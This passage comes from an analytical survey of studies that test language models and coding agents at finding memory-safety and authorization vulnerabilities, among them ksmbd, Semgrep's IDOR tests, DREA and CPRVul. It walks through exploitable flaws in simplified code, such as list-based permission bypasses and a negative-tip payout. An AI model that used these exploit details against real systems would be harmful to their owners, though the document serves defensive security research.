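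Heelan had made this mistake when first proposing to fix the Kerberos flaw by setting the pointer to NULL after freeing the record. `log_off` already did this, and Heelan realized from o3's report on it that the fix was insufficient, because another connection bound to the same session could use the record in the short interval between the two steps. Heelan knew about session binding and had used it to trigger an earlier ksmbd flaw, but had not thought of it here.

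Heelan reread o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw and found that some proposed the same inadequate fix, while others pointed out that session binding made it inadequate. The sample report he published is closer to the first kind. It recommends setting the pointer to NULL, though it adds that keeping the old record until a new one exists would be "even better." Only eight of the 100 runs found the flaw, so at most a handful produced the better analysis. Heelan concluded that using o3 would in theory have led to a better fix, but he doubted that anyone would have read each report closely enough to notice, because so many were false.

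There are good reasons not to count the case as progress on logic flaws. The prompt named the type of flaw, and that gives a search somewhere to start, since a reader can go to each place where the program frees memory and ask who might still be using it. The background note raised the possibility of concurrency. The new flaw also closely resembled the one that Heelan was testing for, with the same function freeing the same record. (The prompt did not describe the Kerberos flaw, so o3 was not copying an example it had been given, and it can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had reported.)

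More important, o3 didn't need to know what anyone was allowed to do. Using freed memory is a mistake whatever files ksmbd is serving, and no decision by the owner could make `log_off` correct, whereas whether the invoice endpoint has a flaw depends on what its owner decided. To show that `log_off` was wrong, o3 needed only the code it had and general knowledge of C, and perhaps of SMB.

The case is therefore best classified as a memory-safety flaw that was hard to deduce. It supports the idea that reasoning helps with authorization flaws that a reader can also deduce from code, such as the one in the second invoice endpoint. It has no bearing on whether a model can discover a rule that isn't stated in the code. Of the three explanations for a gap, it is evidence mainly against the idea that models only match familiar patterns.

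### The exchange with a skeptical reader

In the comments on Heelan's post, a reader named Ryan objected to its language. Heelan had written that finding the flaw required "reasoning about concurrent connections" and that o3 "was able to comprehend this". Ryan replied that language models don't reason or understand anything, and only predict which characters follow which. Ryan found it unsurprising that the new flaw was "semantically related" to the benchmark flaw, and argued that strictly speaking Heelan had discovered it, by reading through the model's false positives. Ryan was concerned that if security teams believed models understood code, they might hand over analysis that people should do.

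Heelan replied that "comprehend" could be replaced with "solve", and that the same claim would apply to a fuzzer or any other analysis tool that solved a similar problem. Heelan cared about whether people could build useful tools with a model, and had given almost no thought to the philosophical question of whether it really reasons. If engineers can verify a model's answers, Heelan said, it doesn't matter that 99% of them are nonsense. Heelan found it more useful to think of a model as something like a fuzzer, from which one draws many samples. Ryan accepted this and agreed that language models would have a role in searching for bugs.

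The two settled their disagreement by setting aside the question of understanding. But part of that question bears on the gap between kinds of flaw, and it can be tested without defining understanding. If o3 found flaws by their resemblance to common examples, it should fail where the resemblance misleads, as it does in `log_off`, where the code clears the pointer. o3 succeeded there at least once, but it also produced dozens of wrong reports from the same input, and Heelan published no breakdown of their errors. If many of those reports also described freed records and second connections, the correct one would look more like a lucky guess. Running o3 on the patched code too would have helped to settle this, but Heelan tested only vulnerable code.

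Heelan's answer about verification also applies better to this flaw than it would to an authorization flaw. Another commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the kernel has a memory checker that detects this type of error when it occurs, so a tool could discard many false reports automatically.

### Later searches of the same code

In August 2025, a researcher who publishes as noperator used OpenAI's GPT-5 to reproduce the discovery of the Kerberos flaw, as described in *slice*. The tool, Slice, found the flaw in all ten runs, at an average cost of $3.35 a run. Slice changed the task as well as the model, so the large improvement over o3's 8 in 100 runs may not come from better reasoning alone.

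Before giving any code to a language model, Slice searches for possible bugs and filters the results. It starts with CodeQL, a program-analysis tool that lets users search code with queries. CodeQL's own queries for use-after-free found nothing in ksmbd. noperator then wrote a much more permissive query, which flagged 1,722 places where the program might use memory after freeing it. Slice fetched the source code around each one and kept the 217 in which the function that frees the memory and the function that uses it are at most three calls apart.

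GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, then judged whether the program in each of the 217 candidates could really reach the use after the free, and whether the free and the use involved the same object. About nine candidates passed. GPT-5 analyzed those in depth and reported only the Kerberos flaw in nine of the ten runs. In the other run, it also reported a second suspected flaw, which noperator had not yet checked.

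So GPT-5 answered a narrower question than o3 had. o3 had to find a flaw somewhere in 3,300 lines, whereas GPT-5 had to decide whether a specific free and use, shown side by side in the prompt, made a real vulnerability. noperator also wrote the query already knowing which flaw it had to catch. noperator didn't run Heelan's original prompts on GPT-5, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the model.

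noperator's post covers only the Kerberos flaw, and the method may not suit the logoff flaw. Slice looks for a chain of calls connecting the function that frees the memory to the one that uses it. In the logoff flaw these run in separate threads on separate connections, and neither needs to call the other. Tools like this can make a model much more reliable on flaws with a structure that the tool's author anticipated. o3's report on `log_off` came from an untargeted reading of 12,000 lines, which was less reliable but did not depend on anyone having described the structure first.

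A closer parallel to the logoff flaw came in March 2026, when Anthropic reported another use-after-free in ksmbd to the kernel's developers. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB*, its model Claude Mythos Preview found that when a user logged off, ksmbd still waited only for requests on the same connection to finish. The developers had fixed the resulting problem for the user record the year before, but ksmbd could still free a shared folder's configuration too early. Anthropic found the flaw by analyzing the source code and had not reproduced it by running the program, though the developers accepted a fix within two weeks. The entry doesn't record how Anthropic prompted the model or how many attempts it took. Heelan's post had also been public for more than nine months, so the model's training data may have included a description of the earlier flaw.

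Other recent discoveries in ksmbd needed much less deduction. A 2026 LessWrong post, *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes*, describes a team of agents that found two places where ksmbd could write past the end of a buffer. A modified version of Qwen 3.5 27B, a small open model, found both after going over the code for a couple of days, and GPT-5.3-Codex found them much faster in the same scaffold. The post calls them "boring overflows" that only needed sustained expert attention. Finding a new flaw in the Linux kernel is therefore no longer strong evidence of unusual reasoning, and each discovery has to be judged by what it required.

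The share of false reports has also fallen. In Heelan's smaller test, 28 of o3's 36 reports were false. According to InfoQ (2026), a blogger named Lynch, who wrote about finding Linux vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Claude Code, put the share below 20% in similar work with Claude Opus 4.6. That figure is one person's estimate, and agents like Claude Code can often try to reproduce a flaw before they report it, which o3 could not do.

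In a survey in *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) grade systems by how much of the work they do without a person, and assign a level of autonomy only if most of a system's results are correct. By that standard, o3's search doesn't qualify for any level, because most of its reports were wrong and Heelan had chosen the code, named the type of flaw and sorted the output. Lbath and colleagues find that by October 2025 agents had discovered, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention.

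Recent models can still miss flaws that depend on several threads or on the lifetime of a shared object. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a use-after-free in the kernel's Bluetooth code, CVE-2021-3640, in which one function continues to use an object that another function may have invalidated. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the code three times by itself, three times inside the Codex agent and three times inside Claude Code. It judged the code safe every time. They chose the example because every system of this kind missed it, so it can't show how common such failures are. Nine misses also don't show that the model can't find the flaw, since a model that found a flaw in 8% of its runs, as o3 did with the Kerberos flaw, would miss it nine times in a row almost half the time. But the model gave essentially the same wrong argument in every run,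 that releasing a lock on the object meant the pointer to it was still valid, so more runs are unlikely to fix the error.

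## Authorization flaws in real web applications: the 2025 tests

In September 2025, Semgrep published a test that, unlike Heelan's search of ksmbd, covered authorization flaws. Its researchers ran two coding agents, Claude Code (with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) and Codex (with OpenAI's o4-mini), on 11 open-source web applications. They set o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to high reasoning effort.

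All 11 applications use Python, and they total more than 800,000 lines of code. Semgrep wanted actively maintained projects because many benchmarks rely on practice applications whose flaws and solutions are widely available online. In one of these, Juice Shop, some file names reveal the challenge.

The agents searched for one of six classes of flaw at a time. In the prompt, a supposed developer of the application said they had heard it contained "several" flaws of that class and asked the agent to find them all, trace each one from its entry point, and fix it. Semgrep's team then checked all 445 reports by hand and tried most of them on a running application. IDOR reports were especially hard to judge from the code, and many looked right until the team tested them.

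### Results by class

The table shows each agent's precision, the share of its reports that were correct. In path traversal, a file name supplied by the user makes the program access a file outside the folder it should stay in. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Both are source-to-sink vulnerabilities. Semgrep doesn't define "auth bypass", which could mean getting around either a login or a permission check.

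| Class | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Auth bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 (0%) |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| SSRF | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| All classes | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

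Claude Code's search cost $114 and turned up 46 real flaws, along with 284 false reports that somebody had to rule out.

Claude Code did best on IDOR and worst on SQL injection. These results seem to contradict the idea that models only match familiar patterns, because SQL injection is the standard textbook vulnerability and should have been the easiest class. According to Semgrep, the agent lost track of data as it passed through several functions and files, and often failed to detect that the program had already made the data safe. With IDOR, it could infer from the surrounding code that a permission check was missing, and it suggested credible repairs modeled on checks elsewhere in the project.

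The evidence that Claude Code's reports are more accurate for IDOR than for SQL injection is weak. If both kinds of report were equally likely to be right, a split as uneven as 13 of 59 for IDOR against 2 of 38 for SQL injection would occur about 4% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). But that calculation treats each report as independent, and ten of the 13 correct IDOR reports appear to come from one application, PY-APP-002, where every IDOR report was right. In the other ten applications, 3 of 49 IDOR reports were right, or 6%, about the same as for SQL injection.

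The advantage also does not extend to permission flaws in general. If auth bypass counts as an authorization class, 16% of Claude Code's reports on the two authorization classes were correct, compared with 13% on the four source-to-sink classes. For Codex, 12% of reports on the authorization classes were correct, compared with 22% on the source-to-sink classes.

The applications may also have contained very few SQL injection flaws, which would lower precision on that class regardless of the agent's ability. Web frameworks such as Django normally neutralize user input when building database queries, and Claude Code often recommended this protection for queries that were already safe. The prompt's assurance that there were several flaws may have encouraged these false reports.

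The study shows that an agent could find real authorization flaws in unfamiliar code, which counts against a strict version of the familiar-pattern explanation. It doesn't show that the agent was better at finding these than injection flaws, because Semgrep could not measure recall. In Semgrep's later test, *3.5x more true positives* (2026), newer models were right in 64–71% of their reports but found only 9–13% of the known flaws.

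Claude Code also depended on being told what to look for. Semgrep ran Anthropic's ready-made `/security-review` command on the full codebases of three of the applications, including PY-APP-002, although the command is meant for reviewing a proposed change. The command found one cross-site scripting flaw in total and no IDORs.

### Reasoning effort

The Codex results are a reason not to credit the IDOR findings to longer reasoning. Codex ran o4-mini at high reasoning effort and found no IDORs. Claude Code probably ran without extended reasoning. Anthropic's guidance from April 2025 told users to turn on Claude Code's extended thinking by putting the word "think" in a prompt (quoted in Willison, 2025). Semgrep's prompt doesn't contain the word, and the command it published sets no other reasoning option.

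Five reports are too few to measure precision, since an agent that is right 22% of the time would get all five wrong in 29% of cases. o4-mini also missed all 13 of the IDORs that Claude Code found, which is more telling. The two agents differed in more than reasoning, including their tools and probably the size of their models, so the comparison can't show that reasoning was useless. But a high reasoning setting was not enough to find these flaws. o4-mini, which used that setting, did best on path traversal, a source-to-sink class.

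A newer reasoning model did little better. In a follow-up that November, Semgrep gave the IDOR task to GPT-5-Codex, a coding model that reasons longer on more complex tasks, according to VentureBeat. GPT-5-Codex made 44 reports, compared with o4-mini's five, and two of the 44 were correct.

### Where the permission check is

The follow-up sorted all 108 IDOR reports by where the application kept the relevant permission logic.

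| Location of the permission logic | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (o4-mini) | Codex (GPT-5-Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 11 of 16 | No reports | 0 of 5 |
| In one function or file | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 25 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Applied automatically, for example by the framework | 0 of 18 | No reports | 0 of 4 |

Claude Code's correct reports in this breakdown add up to 14, one more than in the overall results. Semgrep's total of 15 real flaws for the three models also implies 13 for Claude Code, so the breakdown probably includes one too many. Either way, Claude Code was right in more than half the cases where the permission logic was absent or in one place, and in none of the 37 where it was spread out or automatic.

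One of its false alarms concerned an endpoint that returns information about a project. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```
show_project(project_id):
    project = fetch_project(project_id)
    return project

# elsewhere in the application
fetch_project(project_id):
    project = find_project(project_id)
    if not project.user_has_access(logged_in_user()): refuse
    return project
```

`fetch_project` returns a project only to its owner, but a reader who sees only `show_project` would conclude that anyone can read any project by changing the number. The rule itself is in a third place, the definition of a project. Automatic checks are harder to notice because no line in the endpoint calls them. In another of Semgrep's examples, an administrator's page has no visible check but inherits one from a general class for such pages.

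Claude Code could have opened those other files, but Semgrep found that the agents usually reasoned within one function or, at best, one file. Semgrep reports that explicitly telling an agent to look for authorization mechanisms can correct its verdict, though usually only after several prompts. It didn't measure how often this works.

The breakdown is weaker evidence of ability than it seems, because the groups are not equally hard to get right. When an endpoint has no check, a report about it is correct unless the owner meant the data to be public, but when a working check exists in another file, any report that the check is missing is false. The 0 of 37 result therefore mainly explains why Claude Code raised false alarms, and doesn't measure how many real flaws it missed in code with scattered permission logic.

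Most of the missing checks that Claude Code correctly reported also came from one application, PY-APP-002. Only three of its correct reports involved permission logic in a single function or file, so at least seven of the ten from PY-APP-002 must have involved missing checks.

Semgrep's conclusion that language models do best when the authorization logic is self-contained rests almost entirely on Claude Code's results. GPT-5-Codex doesn't fit the pattern. Of its 44 reports, only two were correct, and one of those involved logic spread across files. It was wrong in 24 of the 25 reports on code with all the permission logic in one function or file, and in all five cases where there was no check.

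In many other false reports, a user could change a number and reach more data, but the application made that data public on purpose. An agent that restricted access to such an endpoint would break a feature, as with the city's register of invoices. Semgrep doesn't say how many false reports were of this kind, so it is unclear how often the agents misjudged the owner's intentions rather than missed a check in the code.

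The real flaws varied a great deal in how much thought they required. In one application, the function that should have checked access to a project did nothing, and a comment inside it promised to add the check in the next version. A flaw in Indico, an event management system, required closer reading:

```
export_user(user):                       # user is the person logged in
    if there is no user: refuse
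    user = find_user(id_from_address)    # user is now the person looked up
    if not user.can_be_modified(user): refuse
    return details of user
```

The function should check whether the logged-in person may modify the account they requested. But its third line reuses the name `user` for the requested account, so the check tests whether that account's owner may modify their own account, which is always true. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59034 Detail*, anyone, not just administrators, could use this to retrieve other people's profile details.

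Claude Code found the flaw, and Semgrep reported it to Indico's developers. Like the invoice endpoint that compares the wrong things, the function has a permission check that looks right at a glance, and a reader can find the mistake from the code alone. The flaw illustrates deduction about authorization better than the ksmbd flaw does, but the model that found it was probably not using extended reasoning.

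Semgrep has a commercial interest in how well language models do without help. *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection* (Moxon, 2025), published eight days after the follow-up, announced a Semgrep product that combines a language model with static analysis. Moxon reports that 88% of Claude Code's IDOR findings were false, but also gives their precision as 22%, which would mean 78% were false. Moxon contrasts that 22% with the 61% precision that one customer measured for the new product on different code.

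Semgrep published its prompt and commands but withheld the applications' names while their developers fixed the flaws, so outsiders couldn't check its verdicts when the studies appeared.

### How much the findings vary between runs

Semgrep's main results come from one run of each prompt on each application. To see how much chance mattered, its researchers ran the IDOR prompt three times on each of three applications. In PY-APP-002, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. In another application, only one of the three runs reported that a search function lacked an authorization check.

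PY-APP-002 also supplied most of Claude Code's correct IDOR reports. If Semgrep had used the run with three findings, Claude Code would have had at most 6 correct IDOR reports out of 52 (12%), and IDOR would have ranked below cross-site scripting (16%). Which class ranked highest may therefore have depended on which run Semgrep used.

Semgrep attributes the variation mainly to the length of the agents' searches. As an agent reads more code, it gets worse at retrieving details from it, and it periodically replaces its history with a summary that leaves things out. Search length can't be the whole explanation, because o3's results on ksmbd also varied, even with all the code in a single prompt.

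The problem extends beyond authorization. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with a known source-to-sink flaw, and ran every combination of prompt and plugin three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result all three times for 95% of the combinations, while two Qwen models did so for 50%. Naming the class of flaw in the prompt generally helped, which fits Semgrep's experience with the security review command.

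Models may report real flaws more consistently than false ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the models' reports that matched a finding from Snyk's static analysis tool, 85% appeared in all five scans, compared with 14% of their other reports. Some of those other reports could be real flaws that the tool missed.

But flaws that a static tool can find are probably among the easier ones. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared the confirmed security flaws from two runs of each model and found less agreement. Depending on the model, 35–83% of the flaws found in either run appeared in both.

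Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) provides the best evidence on how repeatable IDOR findings are. Semgrep had each of five models scan the same repository, which had 27 known IDORs, five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same four flaws every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was almost as consistent. Kimi K2.7, an open model, varied much more. It found seven different flaws over its five scans, but an average scan found only 16% of the 27. All five models together found eight.

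The most consistent models repeatedly missed the same 23 flaws, so more consistent output didn't mean better coverage. Semgrep had deliberately chosen the hardest of its repositories, and recall was higher on the others.

The researchers read the code behind the 19 flaws that every model missed and found that about half depended on permission logic deep in the application. The rest had the same simple structure as flaws the models had found. The models caught every missing ownership check in the code for downloading files but missed equivalent flaws in endpoints for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep points out that insecure file downloads are the standard tutorial example of an IDOR.

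This evidence supports the familiar-pattern explanation more strongly than the 2025 precision figures count against it, because the flaws share a structure and a codebase and differ mainly in how familiar they are. However, it is still one team's interpretation of misses in one repository. A controlled test would change only the type of record in the code.

### Checks that cover the wrong value

*Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, which Konstantinov and Iarlykanova presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, gives 33 examples of what they call "confusion" vulnerabilities, written in Python with the Flask framework. In these flaws, two parts of a program treat the same data differently. A program might check permission for one object and then act on another, or check one value and then process a whole list.

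One example is an application for restaurants, in which managers may change prices only on their own menus. Simplified, it works like this:

```
next_restaurant_id():
    # takes the restaurant number out of the request and returns it
    # if the request holds a list, takes one number at a time
    # if nothing is left, returns the user's own restaurant

change_price(item_id, price):
    if next_restaurant_id() != user.restaurant: refuse
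    item = find_item(item_id, next_restaurant_id())
    item.price = price
```

Suppose an attacker manages restaurant 2 and wants to cut the price of item 101 on restaurant 1's menu to one cent. If the request gives no restaurant number, the program looks for item 101 at restaurant 2 and doesn't find it. If the request gives the number 1, the permission check rejects it. But if the request gives the list `[2, 1]`, the permission check uses the 2 and passes, the search uses the 1, and the price changes.

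Each step in this code's history was reasonable. The function removed numbers from the request so that two parts of the program could not read different values. Somebody later added support for lists so that managers could change several items at once, but that support defeated the protection.

Two other examples involve payments. In one, a shop ignores duplicate coupon codes when it checks them but applies the discounts from the original list, so a customer can use a single-use coupon twice. In the other, the program checks the tip in the web address but charges the tip in the body of the request. A customer who puts 20 in the address and −50 in the body receives $50.

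Konstantinov and Iarlykanova report a 0% detection rate for static analysis tools on these flaws. The programs validate their input, but taint tracking doesn't detect that they validate a different value from the one they use. A custom rule that depends on function names stops working when somebody renames the functions. They suggest enforcing coding conventions instead, such as requiring every part of a program to read requests through the same function.

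They judge language models more favorably, saying that models understand the business context, can follow these flaws through several files, and can find cases where a program checks one object but changes another. They also warn that scanning repositories of more than 100,000 lines is expensive and that results vary with the prompt and from run to run.

The examples suit language models partly because the checks reveal the intended rule. A program that rejects negative tips clearly isn't meant to pay its customers, so a model can work out from the code both what the program should do and how it fails. Each example also isolates a single idea for teaching, whereas the agents in Semgrep's studies had to find the relevant functions among tens of thousands of lines of code.

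## Missing checks, scattered evidence and correct verdicts for wrong reasons

In Semgrep's tests, Claude Code was wrong every time an application's permission logic was spread across several files or applied automatically. It may never have opened the file with the deciding code, or it may have read the code and misjudged it. Better search would help in the first case but would do little in the second.

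### A permission check that names no draft

Invenio is a software framework for managing research data. One of its modules, Invenio-Drafts-Resources, handles records that researchers have not yet published. Until December 2021, the module's function for publishing a draft worked like this, in simplified form:

```
publish(draft_id, user):
    require_permission(user, "publish")
    draft = find_draft(draft_id)
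    check that the draft is complete
    publish the draft
```

The function looks protected because it checks permission before it does anything else. But the check covers only whether the user may publish in general. It can't cover whether the user may publish this draft, because the program hasn't fetched the draft yet. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-43781* (2021), any logged-in user who knew the identifier of somebody else's complete draft could publish it. The attacker could not edit the draft or make a restricted record public. The patch fetches the draft first and passes it to the check:

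```
    draft = find_draft(draft_id)
    require_permission(user, "publish", record=draft)
```

*DREA* uses this flaw to show why a model may need to see the whole repository. A reader who has only the vulnerable function, `publish`, finds a permission check where one belongs. Elsewhere, the methods for reading, editing and deleting a draft all pass the draft to the check, but `publish` does not. The module's default policy also lets anyone publish, so the general check stops nobody.

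The default policy is a weaker clue than it seems. Passing the draft to the check matters only if the policy depends on who owns the draft. If the policy lets anyone publish, the patched function is as open as the old one. According to the project's own account, InvenioRDM (2021), that policy is in a separate package, Invenio-RDM-Records. The package's rule for record owners allows any logged-in user when the program doesn't pass it a specific record.

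*DREA* describes a system that searches one repository at a time, so it would not normally see the owner rule. The best evidence available to it was that `publish` differs from its sibling methods. Comparing sibling methods is a good way to infer an unwritten rule, but it depends on the developers having followed the rule elsewhere. If they had left the draft out of every check, the comparison would not have revealed the rule.

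OSV's *GHSA-xr38-w74q-r8jv* (2021) classifies the flaw as both Missing Authorization and Incorrect Authorization. Both labels fit because the function performs a check but never checks the draft.

### The planner and the explorer

*DREA*, published in July 2026, divides the work between two models. The planner, a large model, reads a function, hypothesizes what could be wrong with it, and requests facts such as where a value comes from or how similar methods check permissions. The explorer, a small model called GLM-4.7-Flash, finds the answers by listing folders, finding files by name, searching text and reading files, then returns a structured summary instead of raw code. They typically exchange about ten rounds. The planner must then either describe how an attacker would exploit the function, if it calls it vulnerable, or explain what protects it, if it calls it safe.

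The researchers tested the system on RepoPairBench, a benchmark they built from 100 flaws disclosed in Python projects between 2021 and 2025, covering 48 CWE types. Each test case includes the vulnerable function, the patched function and the full repository before and after the fix. The model receives the function it must judge, whereas Semgrep's agents had to find the relevant functions themselves. The benchmark excludes every fix that added a new function or file, so it contains no flaws that developers repaired by writing a new permission class.

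Three models each served as the planner. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model given only the function, and the second is for the same model with the explorer.

| Planner | Recall | Patched functions wrongly flagged | Pair-correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% → 80% | 32% → 45% | 19% → 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 54% → 59% | 43% → 38% | 26% → 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% → 53% | 25% → 28% | 21% → 30% |

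All three models improved with the explorer, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by clearly more than chance would produce. If the scores with and without the explorer came from independent samples, chance alone would produce differences as large as the other two models' about one time in five.

Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right, which is close to the starting scores. It would also reverse just as many pairs, calling the vulnerable version safe and the patched version vulnerable. Given only the function, GPT-5.2 got 21 pairs right and reversed four, so it could already tell some vulnerable functions from their patches. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 19 right and reversed 12, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. With the explorer, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 42 right and reversed seven.

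To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers tried two other ways of giving DeepSeek-V3.2 more code. One supplied the whole file containing the function. The other gave the model the search tools directly instead of through an explorer.

| Version | Recall | Patched functions wrongly flagged | Pair-correctness | Tokens DeepSeek-V3.2 processed per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 39% | 32% | 19% | 3,000 |
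| Whole file | 57% | 41% | 26% | 20,000 |
| Single agent with search tools | 73% | 64% | 24% | 442,000 |
| Planner and explorer | 80% | 45% | 42% | 88,000 |

The single agent had access to the same code as the planner and explorer, but it flagged almost two thirds of the patched functions. The researchers think that the volume of raw code overloaded it, which fits the earlier finding that extra code can distract a model as easily as inform it. But the explorer's summaries also include security observations, such as a missing check or an inconsistent authorization pattern, so a second model contributes some of the judgment. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of adding another model.

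### Access control in five pairs

Despite the overall improvement, results differed widely by type of flaw. With the explorer, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 69% of the cross-site scripting pairs right and 71% of the pairs for code injection (CWE-94), in which a program runs an attacker's text as code. On Improper Access Control (CWE-284), the three models scored between 0% and 20%. *DREA* concludes that models do well when untrusted data visibly flows to a dangerous operation and badly when the flaw is a missing protection.

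These percentages come from very few cases. The benchmark's five most common types have at least seven pairs each, and CWE-284 is not among them, so it has at most seven. A score of 20% is then possible only if the class has five pairs, which means the best model got one right and the worst got none. The 95% Wilson interval for one in five runs from 4% to 62%, while the interval for DeepSeek-V3.2's nine out of 13 on cross-site scripting runs from 42% to 87%. If DeepSeek-V3.2 got one access-control pair right, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two classes about 12% of the time, or 3% if it got none. The researchers advise caution because their classes contain between 3 and 13 pairs.

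The explanation in terms of missing protections also needs refining, because cross-site scripting comes from a missing protection too. It happens when a program fails to neutralize text before putting it on a web page. *DREA* lists inadequate output encoding, the usual cause of cross-site scripting, among the flaws of absence that models can't reason about. The difference is probably that a reader knows where to look for the encoding, since it should be at each place where the program writes to a page. For the missing draft in `publish`, only the sibling methods give a similar clue.

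### Did the models lack information or misuse it?

*DREA* argues that the main limit is reasoning quality, not access to information. Part of its evidence is how much the system read. When DeepSeek-V3.2 missed a vulnerable function, the two models processed an average of 1.7 million tokens, 37% more than when it detected one. The number of search requests was about the same, between nine and ten. Across all three planners, runs that used more tokens were somewhat less likely to reach the right verdict (a correlation of about −0.34).

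Token counts are weak evidence about whether missing information caused a failure, because hard cases take longer and fail more often whatever makes them hard. After a long failed search, the counts can't show whether the planner misunderstood what it read, never found the deciding code, or needed code that was in another package, as with the owner rule for `publish`.

The DeepSeek-V3.2 results also count against a simple version of the claim. Its pair-correctness more than doubled when it could request specific facts, so lack of information had been holding it back. What the experiment can't show is how much of the remaining failure has the same cause. To find out, the researchers would have to supply the deciding facts for each flaw. (A later section covers an experiment that supplied the rule instead of the code.)

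The models' explanations are more direct evidence of poor reasoning. Wrong explanations often gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the real flaw was. For `publish`, this explanation would correctly treat the identifier as user input, but it would call only for the standard remedy for untrusted input. A developer who followed that advice would check the identifier's format, and any logged-in user could still publish other people's drafts.

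### A trained model that did best on access control

Results from C and C++ code seem to suggest the opposite. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a system called CPRVul on the 15 most common flaw types in PrimeVul, the benchmark of vulnerable and patched functions. Its largest gain was on CWE-264, an umbrella category for permissions, privileges and access controls. UniXcoder, a small code model that saw only the function, was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 79% for CPRVul. Guessing would score 50%, since half the functions are vulnerable.

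In CPRVul's first stage, program analysis collects the functions that call the target function, the functions it calls and the global variables it uses. GPT-4.1 writes a short security summary of each, ranks them by relevance and keeps those that fit in the prompt. In the second stage, GPT-4.1 uses the patch and the official description of the flaw to explain why each function in the training data is vulnerable or safe. CPRVul then trains Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, to produce such explanations. During testing, Qwen receives only the function and the selected context.

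Most of the benefit seems to come from training on explanations. CPRVul's accuracy on all of PrimeVul fell from 67.8% to 65.4% when the team removed context selection, and to 52.5% when they removed the training on explanations. Raw context didn't help the small models. UniXcoder's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.2% when Li and colleagues added the surrounding code to its input.

They suggest that results on access control improved so much because authorization logic is often spread over several functions, so the context shows whether a caller has already made the check. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't repeat the removals for each type of flaw. They also compared different models, and UniXcoder is much smaller than Qwen. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain on access control comes from context, trained reasoning or size.

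The improvement, from 25 correct verdicts out of 48 to 38, is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Luck probably inflated its size, though, because it is the largest of 30 changes in accuracy that the paper reports across two datasets. On the second dataset, TitanVul, accuracy for the same category rose from 68.2% to 85.1%. The paper lists 66 functions there, but no whole number of correct verdicts out of 66 gives 85.1%. That figure matches 63 out of 74, so the team apparently scored the two systems on slightly different sets of functions.

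The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | DREA | CPRVul |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | C and C++ |
| Access-control cases | 5 pairs | 48 functions |
| Model | General models with no extra training | A model trained on labeled vulnerabilities |
| Added context | Whatever the explorer finds in the repository | Callers, called functions and global variables |
| A success is | Both versions of a function judged correctly | One version judged correctly |
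| Result on access control | 0–20% | 79% |

The stricter scoring accounts for only part of the difference. CPRVul caught 19 of the 24 vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged five of the 24 safe ones. If these functions form 24 pairs, it got both versions right in at least 14 of them (58%), still far above 20%. But the 20% is one success in five cases, which are too few to rule out a true rate of 58%, so the two results are compatible.

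The tasks may also require different things. A patch for a missing check usually adds the check to the function. A model trained on many functions from before and after such patches could learn what a permission check looks like in C and call a function safe when it contains one. That would work well on PrimeVul and fail on `publish`, which contains a permission check in both versions. Neither study tests this. CPRVul's result shows that access control isn't inherently beyond language models, at least for flaws that resemble those in the training data, but it doesn't show that a general model would notice a missing check in an unfamiliar web application.

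Like most research in this area, CPRVul scores only the verdict, so a model that correctly calls a function vulnerable gets credit even if it gives the wrong reason.

### How often the explanation is wrong

*DREA* calls a correct verdict with a wrong explanation a "Lucky Hit". To count these, it used GPT-4.1 to compare each explanation with the official description of the flaw and the patch. Two security researchers checked 50 of GPT-4.1's judgments; one agreed with 96% of them and the other with 94%. Between 26% and 55% of the correct detections were Lucky Hits, depending on the model and whether it had the explorer.

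| Planner | Flaws detected, function only → with explorer | Of these, correctly explained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 → 80 | 23 → 36 |
| GLM-4.7 | 54 → 59 | 29 → 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 → 53 | 31 → 36 |

With the explorer, DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 41 more flaws but correctly explained only 13 more. Its recall was far higher than GPT-5.2's, but both models correctly explained 36 out of 100 flaws. The scoring counted a model as wrong if it found a different but genuine flaw in the same function, so some Lucky Hits may be real discoveries that the benchmark didn't record.

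*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in ten models, four of them reasoning models. It used 114 published flaws, each paired with its patched version, and included the surrounding functions and definitions as context. Each model judged every sample twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of flaw to look for. GPT-5 then compared each model's explanation of the cause with an expert-verified one.

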